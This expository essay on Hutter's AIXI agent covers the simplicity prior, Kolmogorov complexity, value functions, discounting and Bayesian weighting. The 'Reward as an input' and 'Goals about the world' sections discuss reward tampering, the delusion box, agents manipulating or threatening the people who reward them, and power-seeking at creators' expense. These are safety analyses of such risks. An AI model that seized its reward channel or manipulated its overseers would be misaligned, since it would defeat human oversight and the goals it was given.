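# What AIXI maximises: expected reward and the role of the simplicity prior

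## The agent, its environment and Solomonoff's prior

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power acting in an unknown environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At every step, AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It takes that expectation over all the environments a computer program could produce, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The rule of maximising expected reward comes from decision theory, and the weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

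*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from the observation that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy but would not make driving a car any easier, because nobody has written down exactly what problem the driver is solving. Hutter suggests AIXI as a definition of the problem that covers both chess and driving. He did not propose it as a blueprint, and nobody can build it.

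### The interaction cycle

The agent interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), made up of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on.

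A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that never happen. If the robot's camera showed a wall, its policy still specifies what it would have done had the camera shown a staircase. Most of the theory treats an agent and its policy as the same thing.

The environment takes the history and the latest action and returns the next percept, or a probability for each possible next percept. The environment the agent is actually in is called the true environment, μ. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each also has a private work tape. The program the environment's computer runs is called an environment program, q. It can be trivial ("return reward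 1 if the last action was *left*, otherwise 0") or as large as a simulation of a city.

A program of this kind is deterministic, but many environments involve chance, which Hutter represents with a probability distribution over programs. For instance, a game with ten coin tosses becomes 1,024 equally probable programs, each containing one sequence of tosses. Hutter allows the distribution to mean either that the world really is random or that it follows one definite program and the agent does not know which, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

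The agent receives reward from outside, as part of the percept. Hutter's reason is that humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what counts as good. The environment may respond to the whole history, whereas much work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes that the latest observation holds everything relevant. An agent with percepts as rich as video images, the kind Hutter has in mind, would hardly ever meet the same situation twice. In this set-up, the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions. Leike points out that this is accurate for a program playing chess or Go but often false for real-world agents, whose hardware is part of the world they act on.

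If the agent knew μ and had a finite lifetime and a finite choice of actions and percepts, it could in principle evaluate every policy and choose the one with the highest value, meaning the highest expected total reward. Hutter calls this informed agent AIμ and says there is nothing remarkable about it. The interesting case is when μ is unknown and the agent needs a substitute for it.

### Programs and their lengths

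AIXI needs a list of candidate environments and a weight for each. The list comes from a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and an unlimited tape. A universal one, U, can imitate any other, much as an emulator lets a laptop run games written for an old console. For every Turing machine T, there is a program p that makes U produce the same output as T on any input. Once U is fixed, every computable environment corresponds to at least one binary program q, and every q has a length in bits, ℓ(q).

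A string is simple if a short program prints it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and then stop. A string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity compared with its length, because a short loop prints it. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the sequence itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but their complexity is low because a short program calculates them.

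All of this depends on the choice of U. A program for one universal machine will run on another if an emulator is put in front of it, so complexities measured on the two machines differ by at most the length of an emulator, whatever the string. This difference hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of machine matters for AIXI: Hutter counted it among the unimportant details, while Leike proves that unlucky choices make the agent misbehave drastically.

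K is also awkward because no program can compute it. Proving that a 500-bit program for x is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after any given time, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever halt. A longer search can lower the estimate of K(x), but it cannot in general confirm that the estimate has reached the true value.

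### Averaging over environments

The weights combine the candidate environments' predictions into a Bayesian mixture, as an example with two candidates shows. Suppose an agent presses a button repeatedly. In environment A, every press yields reward 1. In environment B, each press yields reward 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know which environment it is in and gives each a weight of ½. The probability it assigns to reward 1 on the first press is the weighted average ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

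Suppose the first press yields 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to this outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. A now has weight ⅔ and B has ⅓, and the predicted probability of another reward rises to ⅚. After a second reward, the weights are ⅘ and ⅕ and the prediction is 9/10. If any press yields 0, A's weight falls to 0 and stays there, because A gave that outcome no probability, and the prediction falls to ½. The agent never has to decide which environment it is in, because it acts on the weighted average of the two, which changes with the evidence.

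AIXI does the same with every computable environment at once. The resulting average is the universal mixture, ξ, and the starting weights are the simplicity prior: an environment program q gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) before any observation. Solomonoff's way of arriving at such weights was to imagine feeding U with tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of 10 bits is 1 in 1,024; for a program of 20 bits it is about one in a million. Each extra bit halves the weight. (The probabilities in ξ can add up to less than one, since some programs stop producing output. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure, and it causes some technical trouble.)

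Hutter connects Solomonoff's prior with two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and the mixture keeps every program consistent with the history. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and the mixture follows it by giving shorter programs more weight.

### Where the parts came from

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. In one of them, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov suggested measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and K is named after him. Solomonoff proved the central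 rigorous result in 1978, showing that if some computable probability distribution generates the sequence, predictions from his prior converge to the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the theory as a formal account of inductive reasoning that combines algorithmic information theory with the Bayesian framework.

Solomonoff's theory is about prediction, and a pure predictor does not change what it predicts. A robot's actions do affect what it sees, since turning left shows it different things from turning right, so it needs a theory that compares courses of action. AIXI takes its procedure for this from sequential decision theory. It looks ahead, averaging over the percepts that might come and choosing the best action at each point where the agent has a choice. Hutter notes that this procedure is a special case within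 game theory, which he dates to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. The procedure works only if one can supply μ, which gives the probabilities of the percepts.

In 2000 Hutter combined the two theories. He extended Solomonoff's prior so that its predictions depend on the agent's actions, then replaced μ in AIμ with this extended prior, ξ. He called the result AIξ, and AIXI is the same name with the Greek letter spelled out. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives the full mathematical treatment. Hutter's early papers use y for actions, x for percepts and p for the policy, and the 2000 paper calls the reward a "credit", c. Leike's thesis uses a for actions, e for percepts and π for policies, as later work on AIXI generally does.

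Hutter's only assumption about the environment is that it is computable, meaning that some program could generate its percepts or their probabilities. Leike argues that this is a weak assumption, because current theories of physics are computable and a physical system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

### An ideal that no computer can run

AIXI is incomputable, as Hutter said from the start. The mixture ξ includes every program that fits the history, even those that will run forever without returning another percept, and no general method can identify those programs. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI's choices are not even limit computable.

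Part of the reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Either will then do, but finding out whether the tie is exact can take infinitely many steps. An agent that only has to come within some small margin ε of the best achievable value avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter show that such an agent is limit computable, provided value over an unlimited future is also defined in a suitable way. They hold that an ideal agent is useless as a guide to practice if finite computation cannot even approach it, and by that standard nearly optimal AIXI qualifies but exact AIXI does not. Accepting near-optimality seems a small concession, since ε can be as small as one likes.

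Although AIXI can be approached in the limit, it is not practical to run. Hutter also designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which he argues is at least as intelligent as any other agent with a program of length l and computing time t per step. Its own computing time is of the order t × 2^l. For programs of a thousand bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, the factor 2^l has 302 digits. Practical work has used much smaller classes of environments, where averaging over the candidates is feasible. AIXI serves as the ideal that such systems approximate and as a subject of theorems.

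### Goal and belief in one definition

Any agent that acts for reasons needs a goal and some beliefs about how its actions affect that goal. Someone who carries an umbrella, for example, wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. In AIXI, the goal is reward, and the simplicity prior, corrected by the history, supplies the beliefs. Hutter also claims that AIXI is optimal. It is optimal by definition in the sense that it is the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ, and this sense combines the goal with the beliefs. Program length is therefore part of the quantity that AIXI maximises, so it is easy to mistake the preference for short programs for something the agent is trying to achieve. This raises the questions of how much of AIXI's claim to optimality comes from the reward, how much comes from the prior, and whether the two can be separated.

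## The reward sum that AIXI maximises

Hutter defines AIXI's goal before he introduces the simplicity prior. He starts with an agent that knows which environment it is in, then adds chance, and finally makes the environment unknown. The agent maximises total reward in all three cases.

### From a known environment to an unknown one

Suppose a robot has ten time steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends picking fruit in its orchard. In another orchard, three steps' walk away, each step of picking earns 2. Walking earns nothing. If the robot stays, its total reward is 10. If it walks, it has seven steps left for picking and its total is 14, so it should walk.

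The environment here is a single known program q with no chance in it. A policy π and the program q together produce exactly one history, and the value of π in q is the sum of the rewards in that history:

V(π, q) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

The number m is the agent's lifetime, which is ten steps for the robot. The best policy is the one with the highest V.

Now suppose the better orchard has fruit with probability 0.7 and is otherwise bare, and the robot cannot tell which until it arrives. The true environment μ then gives weight 0.7 to a program with a full orchard and 0.3 to a program with a bare one. The value of a policy becomes the weighted average of its totals:

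V(π, μ) = Σ_q μ(q) · V(π, q)

This is the value function, and AIμ is the agent whose policy maximises it. Staying at home is still worth 10. Walking to the other orchard and remaining there whatever happens is worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 0 = 9.8. But the robot could also walk over and come straight back if the trees are bare, which leaves it four steps for picking at home. That policy is worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 4 = 11, so AIμ sets off. It would have stayed at home if it had to commit to one orchard in advance.

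Hutter therefore also writes the calculation step by step, in the order in which things happen. If h is the history so far and V*(h) is the most reward the agent can expect from then on, then

V*(h) = max_a Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [r + V*(hae)]

For each action a, the agent considers every percept e that might follow and adds its reward r to the value V* of the resulting history. It averages these sums and takes the action with the highest average. V* is 0 after step m because no rewards remain. This recursion is the Bellman equation of decision theory with complete histories in place of states. Hutter shows that it selects the same actions as a search over whole policies.

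None of these formulas includes program length, and the goal is fully defined without a prior over programs. AIμ counts a reward the same whether the true environment takes ten bits or ten million bits to write down.

An agent that does not know μ has no way to obtain the 0.7. With the simplicity prior in place of μ and nothing else changed, AIXI chooses the policy π with the highest

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q)

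The sum runs over the programs that would have returned the percepts received so far. (A true average would also divide by the total weight of those programs, but dividing every policy's score by the same number does not change which policy scores highest.) In the orchard, this replacement changes the probability the robot assigns to finding fruit, but not the totals of 10, 14 and 4.

### Lifetime and discounting

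The robot's best action depends on how long it will live. If it lives for m steps and knows that the other orchard is full, walking there earns 2(m − 3) and staying earns m, so walking is better only when m is greater than 6. With a lifetime of five steps, the robot should stay, which earns 5 instead of 4.

Hutter makes the same point with chess. If the only reward comes from winning a game, an agent that maximises just its next reward has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Smaller rewards for capturing pieces would not help much, because an agent that looked only one move ahead would still play very badly. The agent has to look further ahead than the length of a game.

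Usually nobody knows m in advance, partly because people will run an agent for longer if its results are good. A common solution is to discount later rewards, multiplying each step's reward by one more factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. One can read γ as the agent's probability of surviving each step. The total then stays finite even if the agent might live for ever. For the robot, staying is worth 1/(1 − γ) and walking is worth 2γ³/(1 − γ), so walking is better when γ is above about 0.79:

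| Discount factor γ | Value of staying | Value of walking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Stay |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.6 | Walk |

The robot's beliefs about the two orchards are the same in both rows.

Hutter calls the horizon, or how far ahead the agent looks, the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. Any fixed discount factor γ introduces a time scale of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which somebody has to choose. One alternative is a horizon that grows with the agent's age, much as people of age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. Hutter favours multiplying the reward at step k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. This makes the agent extremely farsighted, since its horizon grows faster than any computable function. It also brings a kind of simplicity into the goal, because a reward at step 1,000,000 counts for more than one at a neighbouring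 step with no short description. This weight depends on the complexity of the step number, which is unrelated to the length of the environment program, and an agent with an ordinary discount doesn't use it.

Removing the horizon altogether can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter imagines a job in which √l consecutive days of work entitle the agent to l days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 days and then take 100 days off, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working two days and taking four off would earn only about 73. An agent that lives for ever can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more first, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. AIμ makes this mistake even though it knows the rules of the job perfectly, so the fault is in the goal and a better prior would not correct it.

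### Reward as an input

Since reward is part of the percept, AIXI adds up numbers that arrive on its input channel. Nothing in V refers to fruit or to whether the robot's owner is pleased. If a supervisor enters a 1 whenever the basket is full, the robot has a reason to fill the basket. But a robot that can rewire the channel to always read 1 can get the same total without any fruit.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward, which is the true utility of the environment's state, from the observed reward, which the agent receives after a "self-delusion function" has acted on the inner reward. If the agent has changed its sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 whatever the inner reward is. The agent never receives the inner reward, so it cannot compare the two.

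Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after an experiment in which rats neglected their food to activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to wirehead. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent alter its own percepts before receiving them.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out Ring and Orseau's reasoning as a comparison of two bounds. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. If the box exists, using it yields a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent can expect an average reward of at least P by choosing it. If the agent does not use the box, its average reward is some r below 1 if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so it can expect at most rP + (1 − P). With r = 0.8, for example, using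 the box is the better choice once P is above 5/6. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, in which case using the box eventually becomes the better choice for any r below 1.

Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally. He also notes that the arguments apply to an agent with any probability distribution over histories, and that AIXI is a special case. Giving AIXI a different prior would therefore not protect it, as long as it could still discover the box, because the incentive comes from the reward sum.

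Hutter had considered the possibility in 2003 and was more optimistic. He expected that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly, but he thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs. The disagreement is over whether tampering endangers the agent. Hutter assumes it does, while the delusion box gives a reward of 1 at every step and does no harm. An agent able to seize its reward channel and then protect itself would have no reason to hold back, so Hutter's comparison gives little reassurance about a very capable agent.

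*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Ring and Orseau for the claim that AIXI "cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks", since it eventually degenerates into reward hijacking. Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't support so strong a claim, because AIXI would have to find a way to seize its reward channel that is easy enough to be worth using, and some environments might not contain one.

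### Goals about the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in AI safety, argued that AIXI as Hutter defines it can only maximise a reward channel. He was objecting to the claim that a designer could give AIXI any utility function, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and AIXI would pursue it more successfully than any other agent could. AIXI could be changed to maximise some other function of its percepts, but a utility function over the future of the world would require major rewriting, because AIXI's environment programs have no common way of describing the world.

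An environment program has to accept actions as input and return percepts, but its internal workings can take any form. One program for the orchard might keep a list of apples, another might simulate atoms, and a third might contain only a long table of camera images. A utility function that counts apples would have to identify them in all three. Reward has the same format in every program, so AIXI can add it up without interpreting anything else. Whoever supplies the reward then has to recognise the apples.

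Yudkowsky credited Daniel Dewey with showing that the problem is hard to fix. Hibbard reports Dewey's argument that reinforcement-learning agents will alter their environments to obtain reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers intended. De Blanc (2011) makes a separate argument, about how agents describe the world, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of entities and states it uses to model its environment, and its designers may specify its goal in the same terms. If the agent later replaces its ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. An agent built to maximise caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought made up heat, would face this difficulty after learning modern physics. AIXI would face it from the start, since its mixture contains every computable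 ontology.

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) replaces the reward sum for each program q with a utility U(q, a₁…a_m) and keeps the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)). U takes these inputs because everything that happens depends on the program the world is running and on the agent's actions. This agent would gain nothing by corrupting its own camera, since U is calculated from the program itself and not from the camera's images. Mennen concludes that there is no danger of wireheading.

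The difficulty now is defining U, which requires a way to interpret what is happening in an arbitrary program and rate how desirable it is. Mennen's formula uses such a function but does not define one. Using U instead of reward also gives program length a more lasting influence. If two programs return the same percepts whatever the agent does, no observation can change their relative weights. This does not matter for AIXI, because both programs give the same reward. But U may assign them very different values, and their lengths then permanently determine how much each value counts.

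Hibbard gives up some of AIXI's generality to get a utility function that someone could write. His agent infers the single most probable model of its environment from the history, then calculates utility from the states of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his mental model. He would gain nothing by deceiving himself about them.

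To build such an agent, the designer first describes the things that matter, using text, images or measurements, and the agent searches its learned model for matching structures. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that this cannot work in an arbitrary environment, because the designer must already know something about what the environment contains. He thinks it should work for agents that humans design for the physical world, but he gives two simple examples rather than a general proof. In his version, program length also helps to determine which model is most probable, so the same history could have a different utility under a different prior, whereas AIXI's reward sum for a given history does not depend on the prior.

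### Changing the goal and keeping the prior

Defining goals over histories avoids the problem of finding apples inside programs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward sum with a utility function u that assigns a non-negative number to each possible history. The agent maximises the expected value of u. The discounted reward sum is one such function, provided the rewards are not negative. Another assigns 1 to histories in which the robot's camera shows a full basket by step 100, and 0 to all others. The function can also depend on the agent's actions, and the percepts need not contain a reward. The prior over environments is unchanged and still gives simpler environments more weight.

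Wyeth and Hutter want this generality partly because decision theory covers many kinds of preference, while AIXI can represent only agents that maximise an external reward. They also have a safety reason, which is that AIXI's drive to maximise reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators gave it. They would prefer an agent whose users can specify its goal as a separate component. Hutter's choice of reward reflected the promise of reinforcement learning. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that developers now train leading AI systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning is still important.

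Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter give, the agent receives a reward only once, when it first takes action 1, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever earns nothing. To exclude such cases, they require u to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history must determine its utility as precisely as one likes. The function in the example fails this test, since an agent that has waited for a million steps might still end up with almost 1 or with 0. A discounted reward sum passes, because rewards in the distant future hardly affect the total. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous u. (They also have to assign a value to histories that break off when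 a program stops returning percepts.)

Earlier proposals also varied AIXI's goal. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, pursue surprise instead of reward. Wyeth and Hutter believe they are the first to define a general class of such goals rigorously. But a utility function over histories still evaluates only what the agent does and perceives, which was Mennen's objection to an earlier version of the idea. A designer could penalise actions that look like tampering with the camera, but the rule would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any gap in it.

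Replacing reward with a utility over histories therefore does not make AIXI safe from wireheading, but it shows that the goal can change while the prior stays the same. If the orchard robot maximised the number of blue pixels its camera records instead of reward, every environment program would keep the same weight.

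## How program length weights AIXI's predictions

AIXI predicts its next percept by running every environment program on the actions it has taken so far. It discards the programs whose output differs from the percepts it received, then averages the remaining programs' predictions, weighting each program q by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length. These steps are the same whether a percept brings a high or low reward.

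To serve as probabilities, the starting weights must add up to one or less. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so if every string were a program with weight 2^-n, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Hutter avoids this by using a machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another. A program's weight is then the chance that a series of coin tosses begins with it, and since each series can begin with at most one complete program, the weights cannot add up to more than one.

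### Removing programs that do not fit

Suppose the orchard robot shakes the same tree once a day, receiving reward 1 if fruit falls and 0 if nothing does. One program, 10 bits long, returns fruit every day. Another, 15 bits long, returns fruit for three days and then nothing. Their starting weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, which gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. Real programs for this would be longer, but the odds depend only on the difference in length.

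Fruit falls on the first three days. Both programs returned that, so the odds are still 32 to 1, and the robot assigns a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, to fruit falling on the fourth day. No fruit falls on the fourth day, which rules out the 10-bit program and raises the 15-bit program's weight from about 3% to 100%.

AIXI itself never becomes certain in this way, because its list is infinite and other programs always survive. The table adds a 20-bit program that returns fruit for three days, pauses for one and then repeats:

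| Program | Length in bits | Share of weight after three days of fruit | Share after an empty fourth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit every day | 10 | 96.9% | 0% |
| Three days of fruit, then none | 15 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Three days of fruit, one without, repeating | 20 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

The 15-bit program's weight stays at 1/32,768, and its share of the total rises only because the evidence has ruled out its main competitor. The odds between two programs stay the same as long as both match the evidence, however much of it arrives.

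The universal mixture ξ is the total weight of the survivors:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every q with q(a₁…aₜ) = e₁…eₜ

To get the probability of a particular next percept, AIXI divides the weight of the survivors that return it by the weight of all the survivors:

ξ(eₜ₊₁ | a₁e₁…aₜeₜaₜ₊₁) = ξ(e₁…eₜ₊₁ | a₁…aₜ₊₁) / ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

With the three programs in the table, the probability of fruit on the fourth day is 1,024/1,057, or 96.9%.

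### The same mixture as a sum over environments

Every program in this sum is deterministic, but a second way of writing ξ allows each candidate to involve chance:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

Here ν is an environment that assigns a probability to each sequence of percepts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define K(ν) as the Kolmogorov complexity of ν's index in a fixed list of all the environments AIXI considers. The formula is the Bayesian average from the button example, with each environment ν starting at weight 2^(−K(ν)).

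A tree that drops fruit with probability ½ each day shows how the two formulas are related. Suppose a 10-bit instruction makes the machine read one further bit each day and output fruit if that bit is 1. A program covering three days is then 13 bits long, with 10 for the instruction and 3 for the results. There are eight such programs, one for each possible series of results, and each has weight 2^(−13). After three days, exactly one of them matches the observed results.

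In the sum over environments, the random tree is a single candidate with weight 2^(−10). It gives every three-day series a probability of 1/8, so its contribution is again 2^(−10) × 1/8 = 2^(−13). Bayes' rule reduces the contribution of one random environment by the same amount as elimination reduces that of a family of deterministic programs. An extra bit of program length therefore halves a candidate's contribution, as does each observation to which the candidate gave probability 1/2.

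The sum over programs uses ℓ(q) and the sum over environments uses K(ν), but the two are consistent. Many programs behave identically, since anyone can pad a program with instructions that do nothing. Hutter points out that he does not need to replace ℓ(q) with a complexity, because the programs that share a behaviour include one about as short as that behaviour allows. This program supplies a weight of roughly 2^(−K), and the longer duplicates add to it. For example, two 11-bit programs with the same behaviour count for as much as one 10-bit program.

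Leike and Hutter call the two definitions equivalent but not necessarily equal. On a given machine, the definitions can produce somewhat different numbers, but neither falls below a fixed fraction of the other. Leike and Hutter credit this to *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which distinguishes three definitions of a universal prior, based on a sum over programs, a sum over environments, and dominance. A prior dominates another if it always assigns at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns.

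Program length determines the size of that fraction. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the inequality for prediction without actions. If a machine T produces the string y with probability P_T(y) when fed coin tosses, Solomonoff's prior gives y a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ(T)) · P_T(y), where ℓ(T) is the length of T's description. The inequality holds because one way the universal machine can produce y from coin tosses is by reading T's description and then imitating T. If the description is 10 bits long, the prior gives y at least 1/1,024 of the probability that T gives it.

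### Actions are inputs

In the formula for ξ, the actions are to the right of the bar, which means that AIXI gives each program the actions as input and checks only the percepts it outputs. Suppose the robot has made a thousand turns with no pattern. A program that had to reproduce them would need about a thousand extra bits, but an environment program gets them as input and can be as short as if the robot had gone straight ahead. Leike and Hutter stress that ξ does not give a joint probability for actions and percepts.

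The programs must also respect the order of events. A percept on Tuesday may depend on anything the robot did up to Tuesday, but not on what it does on Wednesday. Hutter calls such programs chronological.

AIXI's choice of action does not change any program's weight; only the percept that follows can. AIXI therefore infers nothing about its environment from its own behaviour, whereas a person who notices that she has packed an umbrella might infer that she must have seen a bad forecast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) observes that AIXI could not model its own behaviour exactly in any case, because AIXI is incomputable and its mixture contains only computable environments.

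Treating actions as inputs lets AIXI compare actions it has not taken. Each surviving program predicts a percept for turning left and another for turning right, and AIXI can average the predictions for each action. But if two programs make the same predictions for turning left and different ones for turning right, turning left can't distinguish them. Their relative odds depend only on their lengths until the robot turns right.

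### What the weighting does not do

People often describe the theory as choosing the shortest program that fits the data, which is partly true. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who has worked with Hutter on measuring intelligence, remarked in an introduction to Solomonoff's theory that only the shortest program has much effect on a string's prior probability. In the tree example, the shortest program that still fit the data had about 97% of the weight both before and after the fourth day, so a robot that followed only that program would usually have made the same prediction.

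But longer programs can together outweigh the shortest one. If the shortest survivor has 10 bits and returns fruit, while 64 programs of 15 bits all return no fruit, the longer programs together have twice its weight and AIXI expects no fruit to fall. With the random tree, selecting a single program would be a more basic mistake. Each deterministic program returns either fruit or no fruit for the next day, so a robot that relied on one would always make a definite forecast. The average over programs gives the correct probability, ½.

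AIXI's weights halve with each extra bit of program length, so the odds between two programs depend on the difference between their lengths. A 10-bit program is favoured over a 15-bit program by 32 to 1, and so is a 1,010-bit program over a 1,015-bit one. The weight is often described as the inverse of a program's length, but that would give odds of 3 to 2 for the first pair and almost even odds for the second, and the sum of the weights over all programs would be infinite. Genewein and colleagues loosely describe environments as "weighted by their inverse complexity", although they also state that simpler environments are exponentially more likely.

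The prior gives every program a positive weight, however long, so it doesn't exclude complicated hypotheses. A program keeps its weight as long as it fits the history. Suppose the orchard follows a rule that needs 1,000 more bits than some simpler random environment. At the start, the odds against the rule are 2^1000 to 1. If the rule predicts every percept correctly while the random environment gives each one a probability of ½, the odds halve with each percept and are even after 1,000 of them. A single camera image can contain far more than 1,000 bits, so the robot might need very few images to overcome these odds.

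A program has to output the percepts exactly as the robot received them, including any camera faults, so its errors can't be dismissed as faults in the camera. A bad theory can therefore match the data only if the program also lists the exceptions, which makes the program longer. If a simple rule fails 50 times and each exception takes 20 bits, the list adds 1,000 bits.

The prior leaves out only environments that no program could generate, even as a set of probabilities. The online discussion *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* includes an argument that this omission matters little for prediction. If a computer could reproduce a person's forecasts, the mixture already contains that person's method. When forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the dominance inequality implies that the person's cumulative score can beat Solomonoff's by at most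 a constant, even in an incomputable world. The argument only compares forecasters, so both might still predict such a world badly.

### Predicting rewards

Each percept includes a reward, so every environment program has to return rewards as well as observations. AIXI rules out a program if it gets a single reward or observation wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe the prior as covering the environment's dynamics and its reward function together, with simpler reward functions exponentially more likely at the start.

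Suppose the robot has received reward 1 for every apple it has picked and has never picked a pear. Its history fits both a program in which every fruit earns 1 and a program in which apples earn 1 and pears earn nothing. If the first program is 5 bits shorter, AIXI considers it 32 times as likely and expects some reward from picking a pear. If the robot then picks a pear and gets no reward, AIXI rules out the first program.

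The complexity of a reward rule depends on what else the program contains. A program that models the camera images may already keep track of which apples are in the basket, so rewarding the robot for each one takes only a few more bits. Without that model, the same rule would have to include instructions for recognising an apple. AIXI may therefore assign high probability to rules that a person would find hard to state.

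Weighting programs by length does not make AIXI prefer simple rewards. One of the shortest programs returns a reward of 0 at every step, and it has a large weight until the first positive reward rules it out. For AIXI this environment is the worst case, because the total reward is zero whatever it does, though an agent that valued simplicity for its own sake might prefer it. If the true rule is complicated and following it yields more reward, AIXI will follow it in full detail.

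The apples themselves may trigger the reward, or the robot's owner may press a button whenever he sees an apple. As long as he never makes a mistake, both explanations fit the same history, and their relative weights depend on the lengths of the programs that encode them. If the robot can reach the button, its behaviour depends heavily on which explanation it finds more likely, but under either one it aims to receive as much reward as possible.

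### What stays the same on another machine

All the lengths in these examples are relative to a universal Turing machine U. By the invariance theorem, a string's complexities on two such machines differ by at most the length of an emulator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the theorem to LISP and Python, where the same constant bounds the difference for every string.

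The theorem does not hold for every machine that can imitate all the others. The lecture notes describe a universal machine that accepts programs only as a row of ones, so that program number 1,000,000 takes a million digits instead of about 20. Its program lengths are useless as a measure of simplicity. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) traces the stricter requirement to Solomonoff, who required a universal machine to run any other machine's programs unchanged once a fixed emulator is added in front of them.

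If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights given to a program's behaviour differ by a factor of at most 2^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) rescales the weights on each machine to add up to one, which raises the limit to 4^c. Even a very short emulator of 100 bits allows a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. This factor is enormous, but it stays constant while the evidence can keep growing.

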